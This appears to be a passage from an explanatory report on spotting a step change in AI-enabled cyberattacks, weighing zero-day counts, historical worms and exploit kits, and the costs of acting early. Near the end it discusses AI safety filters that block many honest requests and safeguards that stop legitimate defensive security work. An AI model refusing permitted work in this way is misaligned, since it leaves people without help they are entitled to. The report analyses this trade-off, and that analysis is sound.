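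The proposed cut-off of 48 zero-days in three months is twice the 2025 rate of eight a month. With a steady average of 11 a month, the chance of reaching it in a given three months is about 0.8% if zero-days are independent and about 5% if they come in pairs. August alone wouldn't reach it, and the three months to August had about 41 zero-days if June and July were typical of the earlier months.

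### How the signs would have done in the past

Nobody collected most of these data during the early worm outbreaks or the first years of exploit kits. The table assumes that somebody had.

| Sign | Worms | Exploit kits | False or doubtful alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early exploitation | No warning, since one flaw was enough | Mostly missed, since kits used old flaws | New catalogues, more CVEs for WordPress plug-ins |
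| Zero-days | Missed, since the major Windows worms used patched flaws | Mostly missed | The jump of 2021, the record of 2023 |
| Software with few users | Missed | Missed | More CVEs for rare products |
| Separate groups | Mostly missed | Flagged | Researchers' tests mistaken for attacks |
| Attacks and patching | Flagged the risk, but not the date | Flagged | Many widely unpatched flaws that led to no outbreak |
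| Simultaneous losses | Flagged on the day | Missed, since losses were small and scattered | Outages with no attacker |

A yearly count of exploited flaws would have given almost no warning of the worms. Slammer would have added one to the count, and the package worms of 2025 and 2026 might have added nothing.

The number of unpatched machines was a better warning. A scan for the flaws that Slammer and WannaCry exploited would have found many vulnerable machines weeks or months before the outbreaks. But a scan can't show whether someone will write a worm. Hundreds of thousands of machines were still vulnerable to Heartbleed three weeks after its disclosure, and no worm followed.

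Simultaneous losses would have revealed a worm only once it was spreading. That would have been too late to help against Slammer, but WannaCry gave 46 days' warning of NotPetya, which spread through the same Windows flaw and by other methods.

For exploit kits, the best sign would have been the number of separate groups using each exploit. Blackhole had more than 1,000 customers, who shared a small set of exploits. The first large studies of kits appeared in 2011 and 2012, about five years after MPack but before Trend Micro counted 27 million kit attacks in 2015. Counting the groups regularly could have revealed the market sooner.

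Zero-day counts have given at least one doubtful signal of a step change. Google's total for 2021 rose enough to meet a simple doubling rule, but better detection may explain part of the rise, and no systemic event followed. The total reached a record 100 in 2023 but was lower in each of the next two years, so the record did not mark the start of steady growth.

Changes in the catalogues could have caused worse errors. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 19 days on which a single catalogue listed at least 25 flaws. On 14 October 2023 one catalogue gained 324 entries when somebody imported another organisation's past observations, which would have looked like a huge attack on a chart of new entries.

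The first three signs are still useful despite these results. Unlike worms and exploit kits, AI makes it easier to find flaws and write exploits, which should lead to more zero-days, faster attacks on new flaws and more attacks on rare software. But someone who watches only for those effects could miss an AI-assisted worm that uses a single old flaw.

### Acting before the data are clear

The main reason to act early is that attack data arrive slowly. The proposed test for early exploitation needs two half-years, plus time for evidence to surface, so it would take over a year. If open models keep improving at their recent pace, they would match today's best closed models well before then. A worm can spread in minutes, while some network equipment takes nearly eight months to patch.

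The blogger foxphilip, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, describes the danger as a threshold effect. For years, people could dismiss AI cyber risk because it appeared only in benchmarks and had caused no real damage, a position that foxphilip writes sounds defensible "right until the point when it doesn't". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues for urgency because AI now gives defenders an advantage that may not last long.

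Successful prevention can also keep damage counts low, so a flat trend can mean that early action worked. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that the company's early discovery may have stopped a mass attack that criminals had planned with an AI-built zero-day.

In August, for example, OpenAI acted on incomplete evidence when it tightened security and paused some work on Astra 25 days before concluding that the model was Critical. The evidence that followed concerned the model's abilities and doesn't show that the precautions prevented an attack.

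One argument against acting early is that attacks have risen only modestly so far. Garrity concludes that AI models' abilities have been overhyped relative to the evidence, though he doesn't call the risk imaginary. He writes that Anthropic's public ledger of findings had gained no entries since it launched in May with 1,611, although more than 150 findings had passed their disclosure deadline. He also expects wider access to advanced models to help defenders more than attackers. If he is right, restricting the models because of a false alarm would leave more flaws unrepaired.

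Precautions also delay work and use computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in some training, a longer hold on the company's largest planned run, and monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity. The company took these steps in response to both Astra and the Hugging Face break-in, so they can't all be attributed to one warning. OpenAI also acknowledges that its safeguards sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive security.

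Because attackers are rare, a filter meant to stop them can disrupt many more honest users. Suppose that one cyber request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and that a filter blocks 90% of attackers' requests and 1% of honest ones. It would then block about 111 honest requests for every malicious one. These figures are invented, but the problem exists wherever honest users greatly outnumber attackers. False alarms can also wear people out, and an administrator who has worked through three weekends because of them may respond more slowly to the fourth warning.

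A simple rule helps to compare the two mistakes. If *p* is the chance that the change is real, *A* the loss that a precaution would avert in that case and *C* its cost, then the precaution is worthwhile when

*p* × *A* > *C*

Suppose a precaution would prevent a tenth of the damage from another NotPetya, or $1 billion. It is worthwhile at a cost of $100 million if the chance of a real step change is above 10%, and at $5 million if the chance is above 0.5%. Tested backups, spare recovery staff and faster patching of exposed machines are useful even if the alarm is false, so they can be justified with less evidence than a halt to AI training or a ban on access.

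Costly measures should therefore depend on more than one sign. If each of the six signs had a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, and they were independent, at least one would go off falsely in about 26% of years, but two or more would in only about 3%. In practice they aren't independent. VulnCheck and Google often rely on the same public reports, so a single change in reporting could set off several signs at once. The second sign should come from a different kind of source than the first, such as insurance claims if the first is a count of exploited flaws.
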